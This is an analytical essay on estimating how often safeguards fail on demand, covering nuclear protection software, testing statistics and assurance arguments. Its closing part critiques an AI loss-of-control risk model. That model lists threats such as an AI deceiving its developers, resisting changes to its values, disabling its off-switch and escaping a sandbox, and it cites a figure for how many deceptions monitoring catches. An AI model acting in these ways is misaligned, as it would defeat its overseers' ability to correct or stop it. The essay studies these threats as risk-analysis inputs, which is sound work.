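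The operating data come from TELEPERM XS, a protection platform that the French company AREVA had supplied to more than 60 nuclear plants. They mainly concern the system software, which runs the application programs. In 3.4 million hours, no failures came from faults that build up with running time, such as memory leaks, and two came from corrupted messages between processors. Bäckström and colleagues assign PFDs of one in a million and one in 100,000, respectively, to the loss of a subsystem from these causes. For a failure of both subsystems they propose one in ten million, using a factor of 0.1 that analysts commonly apply when they lack proper data.

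No comparable data exist for an application program that keeps running but gives the wrong answer. Such a fault appears only when the plant demands the function, so Bäckström and colleagues say operating experience cannot give a precise probability for it. The evidence for the 15 values in the table is therefore weakest in the cases where the plant depends most on the program's decision.

In *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, AREVA analysts Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues start from the same standard but reach higher estimates than the Nordic table. They take the SIL 4 range, 0.0001 to 0.00001, and adjust for complexity within it. They assign 0.00001 to a simple shutdown on high pressure and 0.00002 to one that combines pressure and temperature. The Nordic table gives a simple SIL 4 program 0.0000001, a hundred times lower than the figure for the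 simple shutdown, although Mariana Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld is an author of both papers. The IEC limit of 0.0001 is a thousand times the Nordic value.

Choosing the highest of these figures protects against understating the total risk, but it can mislead engineers about which part of the plant to improve. Enzinna and colleagues object when regulators add an event such as "failure of all computerised controls" and give it a pessimistic probability, because the event can then dominate the results and hide fixable weaknesses. AREVA sells the platform and has an interest in this argument, but others agree. Holmberg, Bäckström and Tyrväinen write in *Analysis and modelling of software in probabilistic safety assessment* that the generic common-cause probabilities in most models tend to be too high and may obscure the real risks. Research for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found a lack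 of guidance on realistic estimates that would keep software from artificially dominating the results.

### Six models of one plant

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency tested how much the result depends on the modeller. In its DIGMAP project, eight organisations from different countries worked on the same fictional plant from 2017 to 2021, and six of them built their own models of it. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

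The plant loses its main supply of feedwater, and the protection system has to shut down the reactor and start other cooling systems. The protection system has four identical divisions, each containing two subsystems, A and B, with different functions. In each subsystem, an acquisition unit compares sensor readings with their limits, and a voting unit sends the signal if at least two divisions call for it. The modellers shared one model of the pumps and valves and agreed on the failure data, so any differences would come from how they modelled the digital system.

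Porthin and colleagues assumed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.00001 for each module's operating software and 0.0001 for an application program, values they describe as reasonable but illustrative. After seeing the first results, they changed the data for the mechanical equipment so that mechanical and digital failures would both contribute visibly. The results can show how models differ, but not how safe a real plant is.

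| Model | Basic events | Core damage per million reactor-years | Shutdown signal fails, per million demands | The same if A and B share no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 63.3 | 250 | 0.28 |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 63.2 | 237 | 0.25 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 66.8 | 321 | 0.16 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 62.8 | 238 | 0.33 |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 77.8 | 540 | 0.34 |
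| UJV (Czech Republic) | 5,857 | 73.0 | 450 | 0.12 |

The highest core damage frequency is only 24% above the lowest, but much of this agreement comes from the shared mechanical model. When the modellers assumed that A and B had no failures in common, all six got a frequency of about 51 per million. The digital system therefore adds between 12 and 27 per million, a 2.3-fold range, and the probabilities that the shutdown signal fails differ by the same factor.

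The larger models did not give better answers. VTT's model, with 72 basic events, and KAERI's, with 2,664, gave almost the same probability of losing the shutdown signal. The two largest models gave the highest figures, mostly because of 16 identical input modules that can fail together in more combinations than any available software could handle. NRG and UJV used a shortcut that treats any common failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16, although most such failures would not disable the system. For these modules, NRG calculated 329 failures per million demands, while VTT worked through the combinations in a spreadsheet and calculated 16 per million.

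The agreed software number also led to different results, because the modellers disagreed about what it covered. Most of them applied the 0.0001 to each application module and assumed that all copies would fail together, which put the loss of the voting units' application software at 100 per million demands. UJV divided the figure among the modules and got 50. GRS assumed that a fault would rarely hit every copy and got about 4. The estimates therefore varied 24-fold. Anyone who puts a summary number into a model has to state what it covers and whether it already allows for common-cause failures.

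The group then varied the inputs. In most models, software dominated the results once its failure probabilities reached 0.001. Even at the assumed values, the software contributions in VTT's results add up to 160 of the 237 failures per million demands. About two thirds of that result therefore comes from numbers the group chose as illustrations.

Test coverage had a large effect on the hardware figures. Some modules check themselves continuously, a further test runs every 24 hours, and people carry out a full test every six months. When the modellers removed the daily test, the core damage frequency rose, and stayed above its original value even with continuous checks that caught every fault in the modules they covered. This follows from the relief-valve formula, ½ × λ × T, because a fault that only the six-monthly test can find stays in place about 180 times as long, on average, as one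 the daily test finds. Porthin and colleagues say it makes a big difference whether 1% or 10% of faults escape the quicker tests.

Common-cause failure between subsystems A and B mattered more than either of these inputs. Removing it reduced the probability of losing the shutdown signal by a factor of 700 to 3,750, depending on the model.

### Whether added detail helps

The final results agree as well as they do because the participants removed their largest disagreement, which was over which components could fail from a common cause. In the first comparison, each organisation had made its own choice. This led to what Porthin and colleagues call an "extreme variability of results", which could have hidden every other difference between the models. The participants therefore agreed on a shared, deliberately conservative definition of the common-cause groups.

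One of the choices that mattered most was whether one cause could disable both A and B. Porthin and colleagues see merit in both answers. As the last column of the table shows, two competent teams with the same drawings and failure data could have produced estimates about a thousandfold apart by answering differently. The 2.3-fold range is the disagreement that remained after the group agreed on an answer.

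Porthin and colleagues nevertheless argue for simple models. They were choosing between ordinary fault trees and dynamic methods, which model how the protection system and the plant affect each other over time. They doubt that dynamic methods are worth the extra work, although these could in theory be more realistic. Digital systems have so few failure data that every parameter is very uncertain, and a dynamic model needs more parameters, so the estimate would remain about as uncertain.

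Their results support this argument up to a point. Four of the six teams modelled how the voting rule changes when the system detects a faulty channel, which is complicated to do. This made practically no difference, because the plant was assumed to repair a detected fault within eight hours. The hundreds or thousands of extra basic events in the larger models did not make the total more accurate either.

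The extreme variability is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it came from a judgement about which parts of the system can fail together, not from having too many parameters. A small model depends on that judgement as much as a large one does. In EDF's model, much of that judgement is recorded in spreadsheets, outside the 64 basic events that a reader sees. Porthin and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model requires the same understanding of the system as a detailed one, and that the simple model's builders do much of the work beforehand.

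Whether detail is worth adding therefore depends on what it describes. Without any failure data, an analyst can examine how far A and B share software, inputs and specifications, and the findings could change the result a thousandfold. More detail about the voting rule would barely change it. The DIGMAP results justify a short model by people who have studied the system closely, but they don't justify replacing that study with a summary number.

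The project also did not test the software number itself. All six teams started from the agreed values, so none derived the number from the program's possible faults. Porthin and colleagues say analysts typically use "standard values" or expert judgement for this number, and recommend varying it to see what changes.

A follow-up project, DIGMORE, adds a second, different protection system and a hard-wired backup to the same plant. In *Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture* (2024), Tyrväinen and Björkman model this design using only common-cause failures and a few high-level events. The digital systems no longer affect the results very much, although this is partly because the fictional plant is simplified. A plant can make its risk less dependent on a software PFD that nobody can verify by adding a backup that needs no software.

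### An allowance for unknown causes

All of these models cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, give a formula for the probability of the extra branch that allows for the rest. Let PK be the probability that the system fails from known causes, PU the probability that it fails from unknown ones, and PT the total. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

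PT = PK + PU − PK × PU.

The last term avoids counting a failure twice when both kinds of cause are present. Solving for PU gives

PU = (PT − PK) ÷ (1 − PK).

In their example a risk model gives a PK of 0.1, while experts who know similar systems believe that PT is 0.3. Then

PU = (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.22,

so unknown causes are more than twice as likely as known ones to make the system fail. Everett and Dezfuli treat all three quantities as uncertain and use probability distributions in place of single figures. With averages of 0.1 and 0.3 for PK and PT, the average PU is about 0.23.

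Everett and Dezfuli assume independence because engineers have already investigated the known causes, so the remaining causes are probably unrelated to the known ones. One could object that poor management makes every kind of failure more likely. They partly accept this, since their numerical example assumes that if PK is higher than expected, PU is too.

The Space Shuttle shows why Everett and Dezfuli think the allowance is necessary. They reproduce a NASA graph showing that, early in the programme, the Shuttle's risk assessment had identified only a small fraction of what the total risk later turned out to be. Challenger was lost when hot gas escaped past a seal and hit the external fuel tank, and Columbia was lost after insulating foam from the tank punctured a wing. In both accidents, one part of the vehicle damaged another in a way that had little to do with their intended functions.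 Everett and Dezfuli say that risk models typically miss such interactions, along with organisational problems.

The comparison is good evidence that a model of a new system can leave out most of the risk. But it relies on hindsight, since the total risk became clear only after years of flights. Someone assessing a new system has to estimate PT in advance, and the formula only removes the known part from that estimate. If the experts in the example had put PT at 0.2, PU would have been 0.11, and if they had put it at 0.4, PU would have been 0.33.

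Everett and Dezfuli take PT from experience with similar systems. The failure probability of launch vehicles has never fallen much below 1 in 200 per launch, so they consider it reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than 1 in 500. Suppose that a detailed model of a new launcher gives a PK of 1 in 5,000, and that the analyst sets PT at 1 in 500. Then

PU = (0.002 − 0.0002) ÷ (1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.0018.

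Nine tenths of the estimated risk now comes from the record of other launchers and one tenth from the model. If engineers remove half of the known risk, PU rises and the total stays at 1 in 500, unless the analyst also revises PT.

Everett and Dezfuli provide a way to revise it. They define a completeness factor, PK ÷ PT, as the share of the total risk that the analysis has found, and use Bayes' theorem to update the belief about PT from PK. A low calculated risk can then lower the estimate of total risk, but how far depends on how complete the analyst thinks the model is. They call the effectiveness of such an analysis hard to quantify and reproduce. In their example, the completeness factor averages 0.3.

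They argue that needing a prior belief is not much of a restriction, because most engineered systems develop from earlier ones and someone with no view of the total would have no reason to suspect unknown causes. The second reason goes too far. The Shuttle's history is a reason to expect unknown causes in any complex new system, but an engineer can't tell from it whether they will double the risk of a particular system or multiply it by 50. The formula gives a useful number only if closely related systems have a long enough record.

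Where such a record exists, the allowance improves on a model that implicitly sets PU to zero. It shows the gap between the model and experience, and a long run of successful operation can reduce the allowance. The same run has little effect on an ordinary risk model, which has no event for unknown causes.

### Operating data for digital systems

For protection-system software, that record would have to come from digital systems in service. Liu, Ma and Lane, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, searched two databases for what US plants have collected and reported the results in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (July 2026). Of the 1,580 event reports that plants had to send to the NRC between 2016 and 2023, 43 concerned digital systems (23 hardware failures and 20 software failures). The digital share of the reports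 rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023.

An industry database with a lower threshold for reporting yielded 636 digital events among 2,104 candidates from 1997 to 2023. More than half affected radiation monitors or the plant's process computer, which may have little bearing on whether a protection system works. No cause is known for 88.5% of the events involving hardware and 61.2% of those involving software. Without knowing the causes, an analyst cannot tell which failures could also occur in a different system, or which could disable several channels together.

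Neither database consistently records how many devices were in service, how long they ran or how many demands they received. Without those figures, failure counts cannot be converted into failure rates, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the data are not yet sufficient for routine reliability estimates. They recommend explicitly modelling the effects of digital failures on the plant where possible. For a failure that spreads across several functions, they suggest that a stand-in event or a bounding case may work better than the usual common-cause formulas.

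Better records alone would not confirm the PFDs in use. Showing with 95% confidence that a PFD is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Liu and colleagues attribute 19 unexpected reactor trips to digital failures, about 5.6% of all unexpected trips in the eight years, which implies about 340 trips in total. Even if every trip had been a demand on the same protection software, the US fleet would need about 700 years to reach 30,000 demands at that rate.

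Suppliers have more data. Enzinna and colleagues report 250 million hours of operation for TELEPERM XS processors without a common-cause software failure, and use this record to calculate an upper limit for the operating system's failure probability. But processors running the same software side by side are not independent tests of a failure that would affect them all, so the number of useful hours is smaller. The record also covers only one platform, and Enzinna and colleagues say that the reliability of digital modules varies so much between suppliers that they cannot recommend any generic database as a substitute.

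## The case for system-specific evidence or no number

If records from other systems cannot stand in for the one at hand, the evidence has to come from the safeguard itself. The strictest of the main positions is that any safeguard should get only the credit that its own tests, operating history and analysis support, even if that is none. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) calls for such direct evidence from software developers. This makes a claim about the software more credible because the claim no longer depends on whether the recommended development practices work.

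### How much a run of successful tests proves

Suppose that testers put n demands to a safeguard and it handles all of them. If the demands are independent and the PFD is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the PFD is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The same formula gives the 600 checks needed for isolation valves and the 30,000 demands needed for protection software.

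| PFD to show | Failure-free demands (about) | Time at one a minute | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | half an hour | a month |
| 0.01 | 300 | 5 hours | 10 months |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 2 days | 8 years |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 82 years |

For 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so showing that the PFD is at most 0.0001 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. One failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program, and the earlier successes count fully only if the repair introduced no new faults.

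*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence here means that a system with a PFD above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the PFD is below the bound. To say that, an assessor needs a prior, which states how likely each PFD seemed before the tests, and has to update it on the results with Bayes' theorem.

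The formula also needs tests that match the demand profile in use, which is hard to arrange for a classifier.

### Where testing runs out

Two papers from the early 1990s showed how far testing falls short for the most critical software. Civil aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it will run for a further time t is then

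t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t),

so there is only an even chance that it will last as long again. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion hours, or 114,000 years. A favourable prior opinion helps only if it nearly contains the answer already. Someone who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, and will test for a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million before starting.

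Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take to produce one failure. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, a single copy of the system would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

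Finding and repairing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

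Littlewood and Strigini then argue that adding other kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but not one that is stronger by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n earlier projects. An observer who began with no opinion of the method should put the next project's chance of success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next program falls short. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

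Good practice is hard to convert into a number even at ordinary levels of reliability. The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) calls it astonishing that specialists still disagree about what an engineer may claim for a system because its developers followed the practices for a given SIL. The Nordic table of software PFDs rests on an assumed answer to that question. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that developers follow such practices to remove faults altogether, so success makes it more probable that the program has no faults but gives little evidence of how often a faulty one would fail.

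These arguments concern software that runs continuously and must almost never fail, but most safeguards are needed only rarely and require a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 or 0.001. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If an input arrives once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check every answer.

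The exception matters for protection software because a simulator could supply in weeks the 30,000 demands that US reactors would need centuries to produce. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini considered very long simulated tests feasible. The strength of the claim then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the plant and whether the program that checks the software's responses can detect wrong ones.

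### The worst prior an assessor cannot rule out

Combining tests with other evidence requires a prior, but few people can honestly state a probability for every possible PFD. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, for example 90% confidence that the PFD is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that, after the test results, gives the least support to the claim being assessed. Salako and Zhao credit *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) with introducing the method.

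Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the method to show how analysis can reduce the need for testing. In their example, an assessor has done conventional checks and is 95% confident that a program contains no dangerous faults. The program then runs for 10,000 hours without failure, and the airline or plant wants to know whether it will fail in the next 100,000.

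The assessor has said nothing about how often the program fails if it does have faults. Let s be the chance that a faulty program survives the 10,000-hour test. At a constant failure rate it survives the test and the following 100,000 hours with probability s^11. The chance of no failure in the next 100,000 hours, given a clean test, is therefore

(0.95 + 0.05 × s^11) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × s).

If s is close to 0, the test would almost certainly have exposed the faults. If s is close to 1, the faults are so rare that the program will probably survive the longer period too. The worst case lies in between, at s ≈ 0.78, or one failure in about 41,000 hours, where the formula gives a 96.4% chance of surviving the longer period. An observer with no prior opinion would put that chance at 10,000 ÷ 110,000, or 9%.

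Nearly all of the improvement comes from the initial 95%, which would have limited the worst-case chance of failure to 5% even without a test. The test lowers it to 3.6%. The method therefore still requires evidence that a program is free of faults, and it shows how much a claim depends on that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then use each year of operation without failure as evidence for the next, so that no single test has to cover the system's whole life.

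The assessor's prior assertions also limit how much testing can add. With the weaker statement, 90% confidence in a PFD below 0.001, a prior that puts the PFD at practically 0.001 is still admissible, so the worst-case forecast is never better than for a PFD of 0.001, however many tests the safeguard passes. An assessor who asserts nothing gains nothing from testing, because a prior that is certain of a high PFD is then admissible, and no test result can change it. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that AI components may not qualify for the method, since nobody can give the reasons for confidence that conventional checks provide.

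Which prior is most conservative also depends on the claim, the statistical model and the observations, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. For example, a prior that is pessimistic about the next thousand demands may not be the most pessimistic one for a bound on the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

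Salako and Zhao apply the method to doubts about the tests themselves. They take the PFD of 0.0001 that British assessors set as a target for part of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. One of their assessors starts out 63% confident that a system meets it. This assessor also allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely, and a 5% chance of the opposite. Their theorem then gives approximately these levels of confidence in the target:

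| Failure-free tests | Tests certainly independent | With the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

The right-hand column rises and then falls because the worst prior puts the 5% on a system that misses the target but passes either every test or none. Such a system could pass them all if every test were unrepresentatively easy, or if the marking program overlooked failures. Further successes are never evidence against that explanation, though they are evidence against a system with a small but real PFD, which should have failed at least once in a million independent tests.

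The fall occurs partly because the prior gives no probability to the system being free of faults. Salako and Zhao report that allowing for that possibility brings the two columns much closer, though they call these results preliminary. The peak at about 83% matters more than the fall, because it shows that a modest doubt about the tests can keep an assessor below 95% confidence however many tests the system passes.

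### Limits on what anyone may claim

A claim limit caps the credit a safeguard can be given, however strong the argument for a better figure. For example, IEC 61511 does not allow a claim of fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for ordinary control equipment. For safety-critical software in British nuclear plants, the cap was a PFD of 0.0001. Littlewood and Strigini take this figure from a 1991 draft guide by the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the ONR's forerunner. IEC 61226 has the same limit.

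A cap of 0.0001 would rule out several of the software values in use. EPRI's worked example reaches 0.00001 after a further design review, and the Nordic table goes down to one in ten million. Neither figure is based on a run of tests. Demonstrating 0.00001 by testing would take 300,000 demands without a failure.

The cap also affects how engineers design a plant. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole needed a PFD of 0.0000001, far beyond what the guide would allow for one piece of software. The plant has a software-based primary system with a target of 0.001 and a hard-wired secondary system with a target of 0.0001:

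0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001.

Multiplying the two systems' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) is valid only if the systems fail independently. Under the cap, the safety case therefore depends partly on showing that the systems are different enough, rather than only on evidence about the software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a later design, the UK EPR, required a PFD of one in a billion for its protection system. Two software systems at the cap would reach only one in a hundred million, even if they were independent.

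A regulator can enforce a cap without finding the flaw in a supplier's argument, which is useful when the argument runs to thousands of pages. But the same cap applies to very different programs. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a general limit of 0.0001 or 0.00001, but in 2011 the two denied ever setting one. They think it would be absurd to apply one limit to both a nuclear protection system of a few lines of code and a national air traffic control system. In their view, the limit should follow from the evidence engineers can collect about the particular system.

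Another danger is that analysts will use a cap as an estimate, as they have with both IEC limits. The British guide set the best figure that anyone could assume for software, and analysts should assume a much worse one for a program with little evidence of reliability.

### Arguments and fixed requirements in place of probabilities

Some engineers would justify certain safeguards without a failure probability. Aviation already does this for software. The industry's 1985 guidance, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, sets no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy enough results. Certification depends instead on how developers specify, write, review and test the program.

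Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to set out the whole justification as an assurance case, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. For the pressure trip on Beedle's vessel, the main claim might be that the vent opens before the vessel can burst. The smaller claims would be that the sensor reads correctly at high pressure, that the program uses the right limit and that the vent is large enough. Calibration records, a code review and a flow calculation could support these. A reviewer then looks for anything that would defeat the argument, such as a blocked line that none of the claims covers.

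*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) supports this approach mainly with the safety record of aircraft. It reports no accident caused by a modern aircraft's software failing to meet its safety requirements, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing. The accidents that did involve software came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor before its fatal crashes. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the program would not have reflected this hazard, because a program can follow its specification and still crash the aircraft.

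A deterministic requirement is better suited to that kind of mistake. It forbids a particular outcome under stated conditions, however improbable those conditions are. For example, no single fault in a civil aircraft may cause a catastrophe. An engineer checks this by assuming that each part has failed, one at a time, and working out what happens. The engineer doesn't need failure rates but has to understand the design well enough to trace the effects.

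Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more broadly to using hardware methods such as fault trees on software and machine learning, because these methods assume that failures are random, while software failures are systematic. She considers it infeasible to measure software safety this way, and thinks trying to do so distracts from the design faults that cause the harm. She proposes instead first defining the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work, then looking for hazards within and beyond them.

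Butler and Finelli had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that the inputs that trigger a program's faults arrive unpredictably, so a PFD for software is meaningful in any given use. Khlaaf's other point still holds, because an engineer can't learn from a PFD of 0.01 which 1% of demands the safeguard will fail on, or why.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for advanced AI, but point out that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees for systems whose workings they don't understand. They call for research into AI components that engineers can verify.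 In the meantime, they would keep using numbers, because people cannot weigh one risk against another using scenarios that lack estimates of likelihood and harm.

Engineers can avoid having to estimate how often an AI fails if safety does not depend on it. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, suggest letting an AI system control a plant or a car while a separate, conventional safeguard prevents accidents. In their example, AI handles a car's cruise control, and simple rules based on radar or laser sensors prevent collisions. The AI's mistakes may trigger the safeguard too often, but this is a nuisance, not a danger. To keep the car in its lane, they propose burying a cable in the road, which shows how expensive the approach can be. Bloomfield and Rushby favour similar designs but admit that many safeguards need AI to perceive their surroundings. Engineers would still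 have to estimate how often those safeguards fail.

### The number implied by a decision

Littlewood and Strigini respect some of the practitioners who reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. But these critics also recommend some practices over others. To find out whose practices are better, someone has to ask which lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about frequency. The aircraft record is an answer of this kind, but it took the industry many years of flying to produce.

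Relying on a safeguard also implies a judgement about its PFD. If nobody will give a PFD for the trip on Beedle's vessel, a manager who runs the vessel anyway is acting as if the PFD were at most 0.0083, as the company's target requires. Giving the trip no credit means assigning it a PFD of 1. The rule about single faults also depends on a judgement of probability. It forbids any one fault from causing a catastrophe but accepts that two together may, which makes sense only if two faults together are rare enough.

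The critics can accept all this and still refuse to write an estimate in the worksheet. The manager's decision implies a threshold, and the manager only needs to know whether the trip meets it, not whether the real PFD is 0.002 or 0.0005. About 360 representative demands without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it does. If nobody has run those tests, entering 0.005 gives the manager no new information, and the next reader of the worksheet may mistake it for a measurement.

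## How AI risk analyses assign numbers to safeguards

Some AI risk analysts assign figures to safeguards that nobody has tested. They take most of these figures from published opinion or expert panels, and very few from measurements. The most openly documented analysis is a June 2026 preprint that estimates the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has 30 entries for safeguards, each with its own probability of failure on demand (PFD).

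### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left should prevent the event, and those on the right should limit the damage. The preprint lists six threats, gives each one a probability of arising and multiplies that probability by the PFDs of two or three safeguards.

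| Threat | Probability of arising | Safeguards and their PFDs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself repeatedly | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.6, limits on computing power 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Safety tests and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, limits on computing power 0.4 | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.6, interpretability and monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
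| AI resists changes to its values | 0.12 | Update and oversight protocols 0.55, interpretability and monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off-switch | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, redundant kill switches 0.6, limits on computing power 0.4 | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI | 0.10 | Licensing and access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

Sandboxing means running the AI in a closed computing environment. Corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Alignment techniques are methods of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

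Before rounding, the six products add up to 12.4%. The analysts then replace each input with a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from a lowest value to the most likely value and then falls linearly to a highest value. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing a random value from every distribution. The median result is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

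The right-hand side has 13 more entries. Their PFDs range from 0.45 for decentralised infrastructure and automated monitoring of resources to 0.7 for a global emergency shutdown of AI. Early-warning systems, rationing plans, process audits, international enforcement and another layer of AI monitoring each get 0.5. Human overrides and stress tests get 0.55, regular reviews of the AI's goals get 0.6, and emergency isolation and self-correcting AI get 0.65.

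The analysts report an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale, assuming that people have lost control, and conclude that these safeguards would limit the damage. But their formula multiplies every consequence by the chance of losing control, so the 1.85 appears to include that chance. Without it, their central values give a severity of about 14, which exceeds the ten-point scale because the formula adds six consequences that can each score up to ten.

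### Where two of the PFDs come from

An appendix gives a source or a reason for every input. For sandboxing, the analysts cite informal role-playing games, described on the web forum LessWrong, in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to persuade a human guard to let him out and often succeeded. They also cite a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which notes warning signs such as deception and self-replication in advanced models. Neither source gives a failure rate for sandboxing. The analysts acknowledge that they inferred their range of 0.5 to 0.7 and have no direct quote for it. The games also provide little evidence about whether an AI could break out through a flaw in the software.

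The PFD of 0.5 for interpretability and monitoring seems better supported, because the appendix attributes to RAND the claim that monitoring detects about 50% of deceptions, but the appendix doesn't describe the monitors, the deceptions or the tests. The analysts infer the range of 0.4 to 0.6 from a survey of experts' views on AI in general. They therefore have no false-negative rate for any particular monitor.

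These two entries are typical. For 11 of the 17 entries on the left, the analysts note that they have no direct quote for the value or range. All 30 PFDs have a range of exactly 0.1 either side of the central value, whether the safeguard is a hardware switch or an international agreement. This uniform width looks like a convention, since 30 separate readings of the literature would be unlikely to produce it.

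The PFD for alignment techniques is based partly on estimates of the final outcome, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and a survey in which the median expert gave a similar figure. People who make such estimates have presumably already allowed for the safeguards they expect to exist. The analysts later report that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak evidence that the model is right, because they used such estimates as inputs.

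### Why the result looks so precise

The interval of 11.3% to 14.4% is narrow mostly because the simulation draws every input independently. In any one run, some inputs are high and others low, so the errors partly cancel. But the analysts drew on the same few sources for most of their inputs, so if those sources are too optimistic, many of the PFDs will be too low at the same time. Setting every input on the left to its lowest value gives a 4% chance of losing control, and setting every input to its highest gives 30%. More simulation runs would reduce only the simulation's random error, so they would not widen the reported interval.

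The model also treats the six threats as mutually exclusive, so at most one of them can arise. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1, yet the upper ends of the six ranges add up to 1.28. The analysts use these upper values together in a sensitivity test, which raises the chance of losing control to 17.9%. Using the lower values reduces it to 8.2%. Varying the PFD of the alignment techniques across its whole range changes the result less, from 11.5% to 14.1%.

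However, the sensitivity test never changes all the safeguards at once. With the threats at their central values, setting every PFD on the left to its lowest value gives 6.6%, and setting them all to their highest gives 20.8%. Together, the safeguards therefore affect the result at least as much as the threats do.

Each safeguard is weak, since even three of them together reduce a threat by a factor of only 6 to 9, which is less than a single LOPA credit. If the PFDs are roughly right, a chemical engineer would not count any of these safeguards as a protection layer.

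The preprint comes closest to the first of the three positions, the use of standard values, because it gives each type of safeguard a PFD without examining a particular one. But it has none of the rules meant to justify a standard value. A LOPA team would ask whether the safeguard can be tested, whether it is in service and whether it works independently of the others. Nobody can yet test a global emergency shutdown of AI, and the preprint says only that such measures would help "if implemented". No industry body has pooled data on these safeguards, as the Center for Chemical Process Safety did for relief valves, so the values are not standard either.

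### Expert estimates of attack steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts directly. Their method, developed at the organisation SaferAI, estimates how much harm criminals could do with the help of a large language model (LLM). They have mainly applied it to cyberattacks. The analyst works through six steps:

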